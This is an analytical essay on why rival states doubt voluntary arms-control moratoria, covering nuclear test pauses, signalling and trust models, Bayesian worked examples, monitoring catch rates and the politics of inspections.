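# Why rivals do not believe declared moratoria

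## What a declared moratorium is and what a rival must believe

A declared moratorium is a state's voluntary public promise to suspend a military or technological activity. States have made such promises about testing nuclear weapons, producing the uranium and plutonium that go into them, deploying certain missiles, and destroying satellites in orbit. Simon Cleobury, who heads arms control and disarmament at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024) that the promise is politically but not legally binding, though most states that have made one treat it much like a legal duty. A state can declare a moratorium without any other state's agreement, usually without accepting inspections, and can withdraw it at any time.

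A state that declares a moratorium usually wants its rival to stop as well, or at least to relax, but the rival has little reason to do either unless it believes the promise. Nuclear testing shows that such a promise can be hard to believe even after three decades. None of the five official nuclear powers has carried out a test explosion since the mid-1990s, according to *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*, an interview in the Russian newspaper Kommersant with Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation in Vienna. North Korea was the last state to test, in 2017. Yet late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already. Both deny it, Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban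 treaty*.

### How it differs from a treaty, a renunciation and a freeze

A treaty gives its parties a common text, legal force and, often, agreed means of checking. The difference is visible in nuclear testing, where a treaty exists but is not in force. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996. Since then 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, Kommersant's short guide to the treaty. But it takes effect only when 44 listed states, all of which have nuclear weapons or might be able to build them, have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran signed but did not ratify; India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

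More than 90 per cent of the treaty's 337 planned monitoring facilities already work, although the treaty is not yet in force. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the treaty, points out that entry into force would add the right to inspect a suspicious site on the ground. For now, the halt in testing rests largely on national promises, monitored by the existing network.

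A permanent renunciation goes further than a moratorium. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, he asked for plans to dispose of the existing stocks. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the United States then destroyed them and converted the facilities to other uses. A state that has done this can change its mind, but it must first rebuild what it gave up. A moratorium typically leaves the test site, the designs and the engineers in place, which is partly why a government is willing to declare one and partly why its rival may not be impressed.

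An agreed freeze is a bargain. According to the glossary of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research organisation, the Agreed Framework of 1994 required North Korea to shut down its existing nuclear facilities and accept international safeguards, while the United States, South Korea and Japan were to build it two reactors over ten years. Each side could withhold its part if the other cheated. When a state merely declares a moratorium, its rival has given nothing in return, so it has nothing to withhold if the state cheats.

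Cleobury uses the word "moratorium" more widely. He includes China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and the statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It seems better to keep these separate from moratoria, because neither government had to stop anything it was doing, so the other has no halted activity to look for.

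### Unilateral, conditional and parallel moratoria

In the simplest kind of moratorium, a state stops an activity unilaterally and asks for nothing in return, though it may hope for something. For example, the United States pledged in 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which climb from the Earth's surface to hit a satellite.

A conditional moratorium lasts only as long as the rival holds back too. For example, Russia's current position is that it will not test nuclear weapons as long as the United States abstains, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, a Romanian news report. Russia made a similar promise in 2019, when it said it would not deploy ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range until American ones appeared in the same regions.

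States can also declare separate moratoria in parallel, without a common text. India and Pakistan have each kept a moratorium on nuclear testing since 1998. Bidgood and Revill think this approach has an advantage for states with dissimilar forces, since each can adapt the measure to its own circumstances. But the two promises may not cover the same thing, and Cleobury expects differently worded moratoria to lead to arguments over interpretation.

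A declared moratorium can combine unilateral and conditional promises. In 1985 the Soviet Union promised to stop nuclear testing for about five months and offered to continue the moratorium if the United States also stopped.

If neither side can fully check the other, neither can be sure that the condition of a conditional moratorium still holds, and either may treat a suspicion as a breach. Trump has said he wants to resume testing to be on equal terms with Russia and China, which, he says, test in secret. Russia has said it would respond to an American test with its own. Floyd told Kommersant that a test by any major nuclear power could well set off a "domino effect". The first explosion in such a chain could come from a state that sincerely believed a rival had already tested.

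The table lists the declarations from which we can learn most about rivals' belief. Most of the facts come from Bidgood and Revill. The entries for 1969 and for tactical weapons in 1991 are not moratoria in the strict sense, but they are useful comparisons because a state also acted first and alone in those cases.

| Activity | Dates | Who declared | Did the rival stop too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | 1958–1961 | Soviet Union, United States, United Kingdom | Yes, until the Soviet Union resumed |
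| Biological weapons (renunciation) | From November 1969 | United States | No; the Soviet Union kept a secret programme |
| Nuclear testing | August 1985–February 1987 | Soviet Union | No; the United States went on testing |
| Tactical nuclear weapons (withdrawal and cuts) | From September 1991 | United States | Yes; the Soviet Union answered in about a week |
| Nuclear testing | Soviet Union from October 1991, United States from October 1992 | Each for itself | Yes, though Washington now alleges secret tests |
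| Nuclear testing | From 1998 | India and Pakistan | Yes |
| Deploying ground-launched intermediate- and shorter-range missiles | 2019–August 2025 | Russia, conditionally | No; Washington did not take up the offer |
| Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite tests | From 2022 | United States | Neither Russia nor China has made the pledge |

### Cleobury's case for moratoria, and the doubts

Cleobury gives several reasons why a state might accept even a loose limit on itself. It may want to press others into a similar commitment, which could later become law; he cites the American anti-satellite pledge as an example. It may want to show good faith before negotiations, as the nuclear powers did when they paused testing before the CTBT. Where no negotiation is in sight, a moratorium may still build some confidence. A state may also hope to save part of a treaty that has collapsed, which is how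 he interprets Russia's missile offer after the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

He acknowledges that the record is mixed. France, Russia, Britain and the United States have declared moratoria on producing fissile material for weapons, but the moratoria have not persuaded China or Pakistan to negotiate a ban.

He then turns to the objections to moratoria. Critics object that states can revoke them at any time and that other states can ignore them. They also say that nobody can verify moratoria, at least not by any agreed procedure, because a state acting alone is unlikely to include inspections of itself in its promise. Most important for how rivals behave, he adds that moratoria lose much of their effect when trust between the major powers is low, because "adversaries do not believe moratoria will be honoured".

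This is a practitioner's judgement in a short commentary, and Cleobury does not test it. The nearest example in his text shows unwillingness rather than disbelief. He writes that no country opposes the American anti-satellite initiative in principle, but some do not want to support an initiative because it is American. A government can think a promise is sincere and still refuse to join. Disbelief and unwillingness look the same from outside because the rival continues the activity in both cases, and much of the historical argument depends on distinguishing them.

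Cleobury answers the complaint that a moratorium can be revoked by saying that it gains value the longer states observe it. Years of observance create a record and help to establish a norm. He argues that returning to nuclear testing would be much more politically damaging now than it once was, because the world has come to expect states to refrain.

Events since he wrote give this some support. Trump threatened to resume testing, but Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, told a Russian forum in September 2026 that the administration had taken no active steps towards nuclear explosions that year. Kimball believed, however, that the White House was still exploring its options. He also holds that the major nuclear powers have no technical or military need for further tests. If he is right, the pause may have lasted because these states gave up little by not testing. A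 rival could then learn less from their thirty years of restraint about whether they would still hold back when it meant a larger sacrifice.

A moratorium's age also does little to ease suspicion of secret breaches, because anyone who suspects them doubts the long record of observance itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that annual State Department reports had raised concerns about Russian compliance with a nuclear testing moratorium, well before the accusations of 2025.

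### The questions a rival has to answer

A moratorium's credibility is the probability a rival assigns to its being kept, now and later. People make the same kind of estimate when a friend who is often late promises to be at a restaurant by eight and they have to decide whether to order. For a government, the estimate involves several questions, and a good answer to one may leave the others unanswered.

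A rival must believe that the state has really suspended the activity. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping its commitment. How difficult this is depends on the activity. Cleobury writes that a full nuclear explosion or an anti-satellite test would be obvious, whereas it is hard to know whether a country has stopped making fissile material.

Kimball concedes that even nuclear testing might go undetected at very low yields, and a state could try to muffle a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported an American experiment meant to improve detection of decoupled tests, which China allegedly conducts in secret. The experiment is not evidence that China has conducted such tests, but it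 suggests that a lack of seismic signals does little to reassure Washington.

A rival must believe that the activity will stay suspended, which no instrument can verify because the evidence does not exist yet. A commitment problem arises when someone makes a promise they may later have reason to break and nobody can enforce it. A seller may honestly promise a house to a buyer, for example, and then receive a much better offer before either has signed anything. The buyer worries less that the seller is lying than that the seller's situation will change. In an interview relayed by Digi24, Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency, urged the nuclear powers to keep strictly to their voluntary moratoria, but also called it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing.

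A rival most fears breakout, a rapid resumption that gives the other side an advantage before it can respond. Cleobury raises the case of a country that honours its moratorium to the letter while secretly building up its ability to test, intending to revoke the promise later. Even perfect evidence that no test has taken place would not expose such a plan.

Bidgood and Revill list several motives for declaring a moratorium alone, including relieving pressure at home or abroad, putting pressure on adversaries, saving money and leaving a political legacy. A government may have more than one of these motives. A rival cares about the motive mainly because it affects how long the pause will last. A government that stopped because it lacked money may start again when it has some. One that has just completed a series of tests gives up nothing by pausing until it has a new design to test. President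 Reagan interpreted the moratorium the Soviets declared in 1985 this way, saying that they had "finished their tests".

A rival must consider how much it would lose by believing wrongly, which depends more on its own position than on the declaring state's honesty. A government that puts the chance of cheating at only one in ten may still reasonably refuse to stop if being cheated would leave it years behind in a weapon it thinks it needs. If its own programme has finished, it might stop on much weaker assurances. Bidgood and Revill found that states in their three cases seemed readier to respond once weapons development had levelled off. They offer this pattern as a hypothesis, and all three cases come from the United States and the Soviet Union.

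A rival's trust threshold is the lowest credibility at which it does better by stopping too than by carrying on. The first three questions concern how credible the moratorium is, and the last concerns how credible it has to be. Two governments could therefore interpret the same declaration in the same way and find it equally credible, but respond differently because their thresholds differ.

Hedging is a middle course between stopping and carrying on, in which a state formally observes restraint while preparing for the other side's breach. It is sensible when the rival's promise is only somewhat credible, but it can make the hedging state's own promise less credible. A test site that one government keeps ready as insurance may look to its rival like preparation for breakout.

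## How much a bare declaration can tell a rival

A government can announce a moratorium in a speech whether it intends to keep it or to cheat. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if an insincere speaker can make it as easily as a sincere one. A job applicant who says she works hard tells an employer little, because lazy applicants say it too. Even if the employer thinks most applicants are honest, she can't use the claim to tell which ones work hard.

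A bare declaration can be informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead. Two friends who want to meet can trust each other about which café they are heading for, since neither gains by misleading the other. But a state that planned to keep testing in secret would have reasons to make the same announcement as a sincere one. It would gain if its rival stopped testing, and it might want the approval of voters or neutral governments whatever the rival did.

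The closest systematic evidence concerns pledges never to use nuclear weapons first. In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024) examined how adversaries reacted to such pledges by the Soviet Union, China and India. Adversaries seem to have believed a pledge only when relations were already fairly benign, or when the other state's forces could not strike them first. In an earlier summary of the research, Talmadge says these conditions do not depend on whether the state has made a pledge. If that is right, the pledges added little, because the adversaries who believed them had little to fear anyway. A moratorium is somewhat different, since a rival can often watch for the halted activity in peacetime, so the finding probably applies best to the first weeks after an announcement, when the rival has only the words to judge.

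A declaration can be more credible if other people spend money because of it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the British Journal of Political Science, presents a model in which well-meaning leaders can reveal their intentions simply by stating them. This works when firms under intense competition make expensive adjustments because they expect the two countries to cooperate. Nuclear testing seems to have no obvious equivalent of these firms, since governments own the test sites and employ or hire the people who work there.

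### Sinking costs and tying hands

A costly signal is an action that a sincere state would take but whose cost would usually deter an insincere one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can send one. They can sink costs by spending at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by exposing themselves to a later penalty if they fail to follow through, typically punishment by domestic audiences. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

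The second idea is older than Fearon's article. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who was trying in the 1950s to explain how the United States could credibly threaten to go to war for interests far from home.

A state declaring a moratorium could sink costs by filling in its test shafts, or by cancelling a series of tests it had already paid to prepare. It could tie its hands by writing the moratorium into law. A bare declaration sinks almost no costs. It may tie a leader's hands a little, if people at home or abroad would think less of a leader who broke it. But they can punish only a breach they find out about, and a leader who resumes testing on the grounds that the rival cheated may even gain support. The leader can also withdraw the moratorium openly, which breaks no promise if the declaration allowed for it.

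Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's list is incomplete. He adds instalment costs, which a state must pay in the future whatever its rival does, and reducible costs, which it pays now but can recover by doing what it said it would, much as a tenant recovers a deposit. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost.

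Quek then ran experiments on how credible people found each kind of signal. Sunk costs, tied hands and instalments made a signal more credible only when the cost was high, while even small reducible costs helped. If governments react in the same way, a state that adds a modest gesture to its declaration may gain no credibility from it. Something like a deposit might work better, though it is unclear who would hold one for a great power.

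### Kydd's model of reassurance

The definitions that Quek quotes from Fearon describe a state trying to show that it will stand firm against a challenger. A state that declares a moratorium usually wants to show instead that it will not take advantage of a rival that also stops. Kydd (2000) studied this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, and his central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

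Yoder and Haynes (2020) restate the model in a simple form in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Each state is either benign or hostile, and it knows its own type but can only estimate the other's. Both types get 0 if neither side cooperates, and −1 if they cooperate while the other side does not. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other's cooperation, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Both types therefore lose equally from being exploited, but when the other side cooperates, only a hostile state gives up a higher payoff by cooperating too.

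The states meet twice, and after the first round each sees what the other did. Let t be the probability that the other state is benign, and let α be the size of the first-round stakes relative to the second-round stakes. Suppose benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states do not, so each state learns the other's type.

A hostile state might imitate a benign one in the first round to exploit the other state in the second. This would gain it 2 if the other state is benign, or 2t on average. Imitation lowers its first-round payoff by α against either type, from 2α to α against a benign state and from 0 to −α against a hostile one. So imitation is not worthwhile when α is greater than 2t.

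A benign state that cooperates loses α if the other state is hostile, but gains α immediately and another 2 in the second round if the other is benign. It will cooperate as long as (1 − t)α is less than t(α + 2).

When t is one third, both conditions hold if α is between two thirds and 2. When t is one tenth, α must be between 0.2 and 0.25. Below the range, hostile states find it worthwhile to pretend to be benign, and above it benign states are too afraid to take the first step. Kydd concludes that benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. But very distrustful states must start with a small step, and they have little room for error in choosing its size.

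Offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst about each other's intentions, doubt that any gesture is in practice both safe enough to make and risky enough to convince a rival. They argue that a state insecure enough to need reassurance will find any meaningful gesture too dangerous, and that hostile states will also make any gesture that is safe.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played the game for money in a laboratory at Purdue University. The players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign (one third, one half or two thirds). After seeing their partner's first move, they guessed the partner's type and said how sure they were.

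Kydd was right about the direction of the effects of higher stakes. Benign players accounted for less than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes, as he predicted, but they cooperated much less than they should have. With all levels of initial trust taken together, at most just over 40 per cent of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. When initial trust was high, cooperation was the rational choice for all benign players, yet the figure never exceeded 54 per cent. Contrary to Kydd, low initial trust also made reassurance considerably harder.

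Much of the shortfall seems to have come from undue pessimism. Benign players who refused to cooperate when they should have raised their trust less after a friendly move than players who cooperated, and guessed their partner's type correctly only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that policymakers may be more rational than students. Still, if some people discount a gesture that cost the other side money, a bare declaration is unlikely to convince them.

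### The trust threshold

Even a rival that updates its beliefs perfectly has to decide how much credibility is enough. The table gives illustrative payoffs for a rival that has just heard a declaration.

| | Declaring state keeps the pause | Declaring state cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stops too | 3 | −6 |
| Rival carries on | 2 | 0 |

Let G be what the rival gains from mutual restraint compared with carrying on alone. Here G is 3 − 2 = 1. Let L be what it loses by stopping while the declaring state cheats, compared with carrying on. Here L is 0 − (−6) = 6. If p is the moratorium's credibility, stopping brings an expected gain of pG and an expected loss of (1 − p)L. The rival does better by stopping when

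pG ≥ (1 − p)L,

so the trust threshold is

p* = L / (L + G) = 6/7, or about 0.86.

This rival prefers mutual restraint to the other three outcomes. It should still carry on if it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other side will cheat, because it would lose six times as much if it stopped and the other side cheated as it would gain if both stopped.

How far could a declaration raise credibility? Suppose the rival starts at 0.5, so that it thinks the other state equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and suppose for now that sincere states keep their moratoria and insincere ones do not. Sincere states make a declaration 90 per cent of the time. Insincere states do so 60 per cent of the time, since talk is cheap but some of them do not bother. By Bayes' rule, the rival's credibility estimate after hearing the declaration is

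(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The declaration raises the rival's estimate that the declaring state is sincere, but by far too little to justify stopping. Suppose the state adds a burdensome step that only 10 per cent of insincere states would take, while sincere states remain as willing as before. The estimate becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the rival should stop.

The strength of each signal as evidence depends only on the ratio between the two percentages. That ratio is 1.5 for the bare declaration and 9 for the costly step, and this rival needs at least 6. A more suspicious rival needs a higher ratio. If it began at 0.25, the same costly step would bring it only to 0.75, and it would carry on.

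A bare declaration can change what a rival does only if the rival is already close to stopping. In the example, it would matter only to a rival with a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6. A rival with a lower threshold would have stopped anyway, and one with a higher threshold would carry on despite the declaration. If G is 1, a threshold in that range means L is between 1 and 1.5, so the rival has fairly little to lose from being cheated.

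Suppose instead that carrying on alone is worth 4 to the rival rather than 2, perhaps because it wants a new warhead that it cannot finish without testing. Then G is 3 − 4 = −1, and the formula gives a threshold of 6/5, which no probability can reach. Even if the rival were certain that the other state would keep the pause, it would get 3 by stopping and 4 by carrying on. Better inspections might persuade a rival that doubts the moratorium, but they would not change this rival's choice, because it is unwilling to stop even when it believes the declaration. It may still cite doubts in public, since they are easier to defend than a wish to keep testing while the other side has stopped.

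Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks something like this is the more basic problem today. He argues that before experts can work out how to make an agreement enforceable, both sides must be open in principle to making one, and he did not think they were. Nothing comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened leaders, so they saw little harm in failing to agree. Some also wanted to save arms control as a bargaining chip. A Russian official who favoured it, for example, would have to overcome colleagues who preferred to hold it back for negotiations over Ukraine. Weisiger has negotiated agreements in mind, but the same considerations would lower G for a government deciding whether to answer a moratorium, since it would be giving away a concession it had hoped to trade.

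### When the timing suits the declaring state

A state that has just finished a series of tests gives up little by pausing, so an insincere state in this position would be about as willing to declare a moratorium as a sincere one. If each would declare one 90 per cent of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and a rival that put the chance of sincerity at 0.5 before the declaration would still put it at 0.5 afterwards.

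However, it does not fall below 0.5, because sincere governments also find it easiest to stop when a test series is over and their own weapons scientists will object less. Convenient timing makes a declaration uninformative rather than suspicious. India and Pakistan declared their moratoria shortly after their own tests in 1998, and both have kept them.

A leading state may fully intend to keep a mutual pause because the pause would preserve its lead. Its promise could then be credible but still unattractive, since the rival would be agreeing to stay behind. In the model's terms, p may be high while G is low or negative. President Reagan objected to the Soviet moratorium of 1985 partly for this reason. Bidgood and Revill record his complaint that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up.

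If the declaring state is behind, the leader may suspect that the moratorium is meant to slow it down while the declaring state prepares its next weapon. The declaring state gives up little by not testing a device it has not yet built. The leader might believe that the pause will hold this year and still expect it to end as soon as the device is ready.

A state could make its sincerity clearer by stopping when this would disrupt its programme, for example halfway through a series with the next device already in the shaft. But even sincere governments will seldom want to do this. Suppose 30 per cent of them would, compared with 3 per cent of insincere ones. Stopping would then be ten times as likely from a sincere government, and a rival that saw it would raise its estimate of the probability of sincerity from 0.5 to about 0.91. But seven out of ten sincere governments would never send the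 signal. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory study, cooperative moves at the highest stakes were likewise the most informative and the least common.

Bidgood and Revill suggest that states that want a response would find it less painful to act when both sides are at a similar stage of military modernisation, since neither then has much more to lose than the other. They expect few such opportunities in the nuclear field for now, because the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals and some are enlarging them. They think better opportunities may come in the medium term, once money and political support for these programmes level off.

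### Limits of the model

The calculation assumes both sides know the payoffs. The rival needs to know L and G to find its own threshold, and the declaring state needs at least a rough idea of them to choose a large enough sacrifice. But a government may not know what it would lose if the other side cheated, because that depends on how far the other side's secret work has progressed. The two sides may also disagree about how big a sacrifice a gesture is. A government may see closing an old test site as a real sacrifice, while its rival assumes the site was due to close anyway.

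Kydd assumes that a state may be unsure which type it faces but knows what each type wants. Real governments do not come in two types, and officials within one government may want different things. The percentages in the worked example are also more precise than anything a rival could know, because nobody has a large sample of sincere and insincere states in which to count how often each declares a moratorium. The example shows how the quantities are related, but 0.86 is not an estimate for any real case.

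The starting estimate of 0.5 is an assumption. A real rival would base its estimate on the other state's past conduct and political system, and on relations between the two. It would also revise that estimate as monitoring results came in, whereas the example stops at the announcement.

The rival in the example can only stop or carry on. A rival that hedges, say by stopping its tests while keeping a site ready, would lose less if the other state cheated. If readiness cut that loss, L, from 6 to 2, the threshold would fall from 0.86 to 0.67. This might make a pause possible even when the rival can't fully trust the other state.

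The most generous assumption is probably that a sincere state always keeps its moratorium. A government can mean its promise and then, two years later, lose an election or discover a fault in a warhead. If sincere states keep their moratoria nine times out of ten, a rival that is 90 per cent sure of the other state's sincerity after the costly step should be only 81 per cent sure (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) that the moratorium will last. That is below the threshold, so the rival should carry on.

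## Whether a rival can check that the pause is being kept

Moratoria rarely come with inspections, so a government that doubts one usually has to look for breaches from outside, using its own satellites, seismometers, spies and intercepted messages, and any data that international networks publish.

An unusually good network monitors nuclear testing. The test-ban organisation in Vienna has 307 certified facilities, which pick up shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive traces. Floyd (2026) says in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the organisation can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In remarks reported by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, he said it is "way less confident" below that size.

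Satellite images also help, though they are often ambiguous. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that in 2023 the New York Times published an analyst's finding that China had resumed drilling and building at Lop Nur, its old test site. A government might do such work because it plans to test, is hedging against an American test, or runs experiments there that involve no nuclear explosion.

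### What it is worth to find nothing

The rival in the worked example put the moratorium's credibility at 0.6 after a bare declaration and had a trust threshold of 6/7. Suppose its monitoring catches 30 per cent of breaches and never raises a false alarm, and that it watches for a year and finds nothing. It would always find nothing if the other state were keeping the pause, but it would also find nothing 70 per cent of the time if the other state were cheating. Its new estimate is

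0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.68.

This is a small improvement for a year's work. Someone who glances into a dark room and doesn't see the cat has learned little about where the cat is. If the monitoring caught 90 per cent of breaches, the same result would raise credibility to 0.94. For any catch rate d, the estimate is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − d)),

which reaches 6/7 when d is 0.75. A more suspicious rival needs better monitoring. If it started at 0.3, it would need a catch rate of about 93 per cent.

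Longer monitoring can sometimes make up for weak instruments. If the other state cheats every year and each year brings an independent 30 per cent chance of catching it, four years of monitoring would have a 76 per cent chance of exposing it, just enough for this rival. But if the state can hide its cheating from the instruments completely, monitoring for longer does not help.

Monitoring can also lower the threshold, because a rival that learns of a breach early loses less. If early warning cut the loss L from 6 to 3, the threshold would fall to 0.75, and a catch rate of 50 per cent would be enough.

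The assumption of no false alarms is generous. Suppose that in 5 per cent of years, an earthquake near the test site of a state that is keeping its promise looks like an explosion. With a catch rate of 30 per cent, an alarm would lower the rival's estimate that the state is keeping its promise from 0.6 to 0.2, so an accusation based on that alarm would still have a one-in-five chance of being false.

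Nobody knows what share of breaches are caught, because a government can count the ones it has found but can only guess how many it has missed.

### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

The declaring state could make violations easier to detect by letting the rival's inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why a state might refuse even if it has really stopped. The paper argues that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom agree to limit their arms, since a state can prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access to its territory.

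The problem with inspections is probably that they reveal too much. Inspectors who confirm that a military base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement has to give the monitoring state enough access to catch breaches without endangering the monitored state, and sometimes no level of access does both.

In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another watches. The watching state can miss a breach but never raises a false alarm, as in the example above. Each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Everyone notices a success, and the watching state detects a failed attempt with probability τ.

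An agreement saves both states the cost of an arms race or a war. Let S be their total saving, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. Let V be what the new weapons would be worth to the arming state, compared with being caught and punished. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, a simplification of the published model, the arming state can be induced to comply when

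[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λV − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that cheating would forfeit it. The right side is the state's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of the attempt. If k is 0.2, λ is 0.2, S is 2 and V is 5, the watching state must detect at least 25 per cent of failed attempts. If the weapons are worth twice as much (V is 10), it must detect about 88 per cent.

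Satellites and spies may reach the first figure but not the second. Inspections might reach the second, but what the inspectors learn could improve the watching state's chances in a war so much that it would do better to break the agreement and use the information. The other state can foresee this and keep the inspectors out.

A declared moratorium lacks this reward unless the rival stops too, so even excellent monitoring might do little to discourage cheating.

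Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, they argue, Iraq had nothing to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive international inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq had permanently given up its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war.

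Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful arms limits of the period covered only capital ships, the largest warships, which governments could count reliably through espionage.

Coe and Vaynman find that in virtually every Cold War negotiation between the superpowers, the governments worried that inspections would reveal more than whether a deal was being kept. Most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The few that included inspections were ones where both governments thought inspectors would learn little else.

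These were large arms races, which by their count account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. The governments' motives are less certain. Fear of espionage is a respectable reason for refusing inspectors, so a government that simply wanted to go on arming could give it too. The Cold War exceptions support the argument, because unwillingness alone would not explain why governments came to accept inspections that revealed little. Still, it is difficult to judge afterwards how much a government feared espionage at the time.

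If this account of Iraq is right, a state's refusal to admit inspectors is only weak evidence that it is cheating. Suppose 80 per cent of states that are keeping a moratorium would turn inspectors away, compared with 95 per cent of those that are cheating. A rival that saw a 60 per cent chance that the moratorium was being kept should then lower its estimate only to about 56 per cent after a refusal.

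### Technologies that are hard to monitor

This trade-off is much worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point to two properties that matter: how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

A rival needs closer inspections to catch a breach when the military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart. This may be because they look alike, because the same equipment makes both, because states deploy both in similar ways, or because a state can quickly convert one into the other. Many military drones, for example, look the same as civilian ones, while a battleship looks very different from a cargo ship.

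The more widely a state uses a technology, the more dangerous it is to let inspectors in, because they can learn more about things that the agreement doesn't cover. An inspector who visits a shipyard to look for battleships, for example, will also see the other military and commercial vessels there.

Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 military technologies on both properties, using case studies of attempts to control them. The table shows the pattern they found.

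| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: states had many ways to verify limits | Warships and aircraft: states relied on intelligence or limited access |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Monitoring compute, the computing power behind AI systems, may run into similar trouble. They do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. States may also have refused to limit some of these weapons because they wanted them. Their reply is that states have failed to agree even on limits that seemed to be in their interest, such as those on expensive or destabilising weapons.

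A moratorium can sometimes avoid the dead zone by covering a visible event instead of a whole technology. A net for clearing space debris closely resembles a weapon for capturing satellites, and the superpowers failed to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. But the American pledge of 2022 covers only destructive anti-satellite missile tests, which other states would notice. A rival can check compliance with such a pledge more easily, but it still has to worry about breakout.

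### Three inspections or seven

The 75 per cent catch rate in the worked example follows from assumed payoffs and an assumed starting estimate. Real governments argue about both, and about which breaches they need to catch. The 1963 negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests show how political these arguments can become.

By then the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating on and off for more than four years. Seismologists could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. It had reduced its demand to seven visits a year. Moscow offered two or three, and regarded larger numbers as a cover for espionage. They never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect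 the other's tests without inspectors, and allowed underground testing to continue.

A simple calculation can help judge whether three or seven visits a year would have been enough. Suppose that 20 suspicious tremors occur each year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site when they visit it. Three visits would have a 15 per cent chance of exposing the test, and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. If the state held one secret test a year for five years, the chance of catching at least one would be about 56 per cent with three annual visits and 88 per cent with seven.

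A government that feared a single test would reject both numbers. One that feared only a long series of tests, and wanted a 75 per cent catch rate, would accept seven and reject three. Another might accept three if it thought Soviet leaders would never risk a 56 per cent chance of exposure. Better seismology could reduce the number of suspicious tremors, but governments would still have to judge which breaches mattered and how much risk Soviet leaders would take.

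An American president also needed two thirds of the Senate's votes to ratify a treaty, so the number had to satisfy people who distrusted any ban. Coe and Vaynman place Nancy Gallagher's 1997 and 1999 studies of verification among the works that treat domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control and espionage as a lesser one. On that view, whether verification is adequate depends partly on who at home has to accept it.

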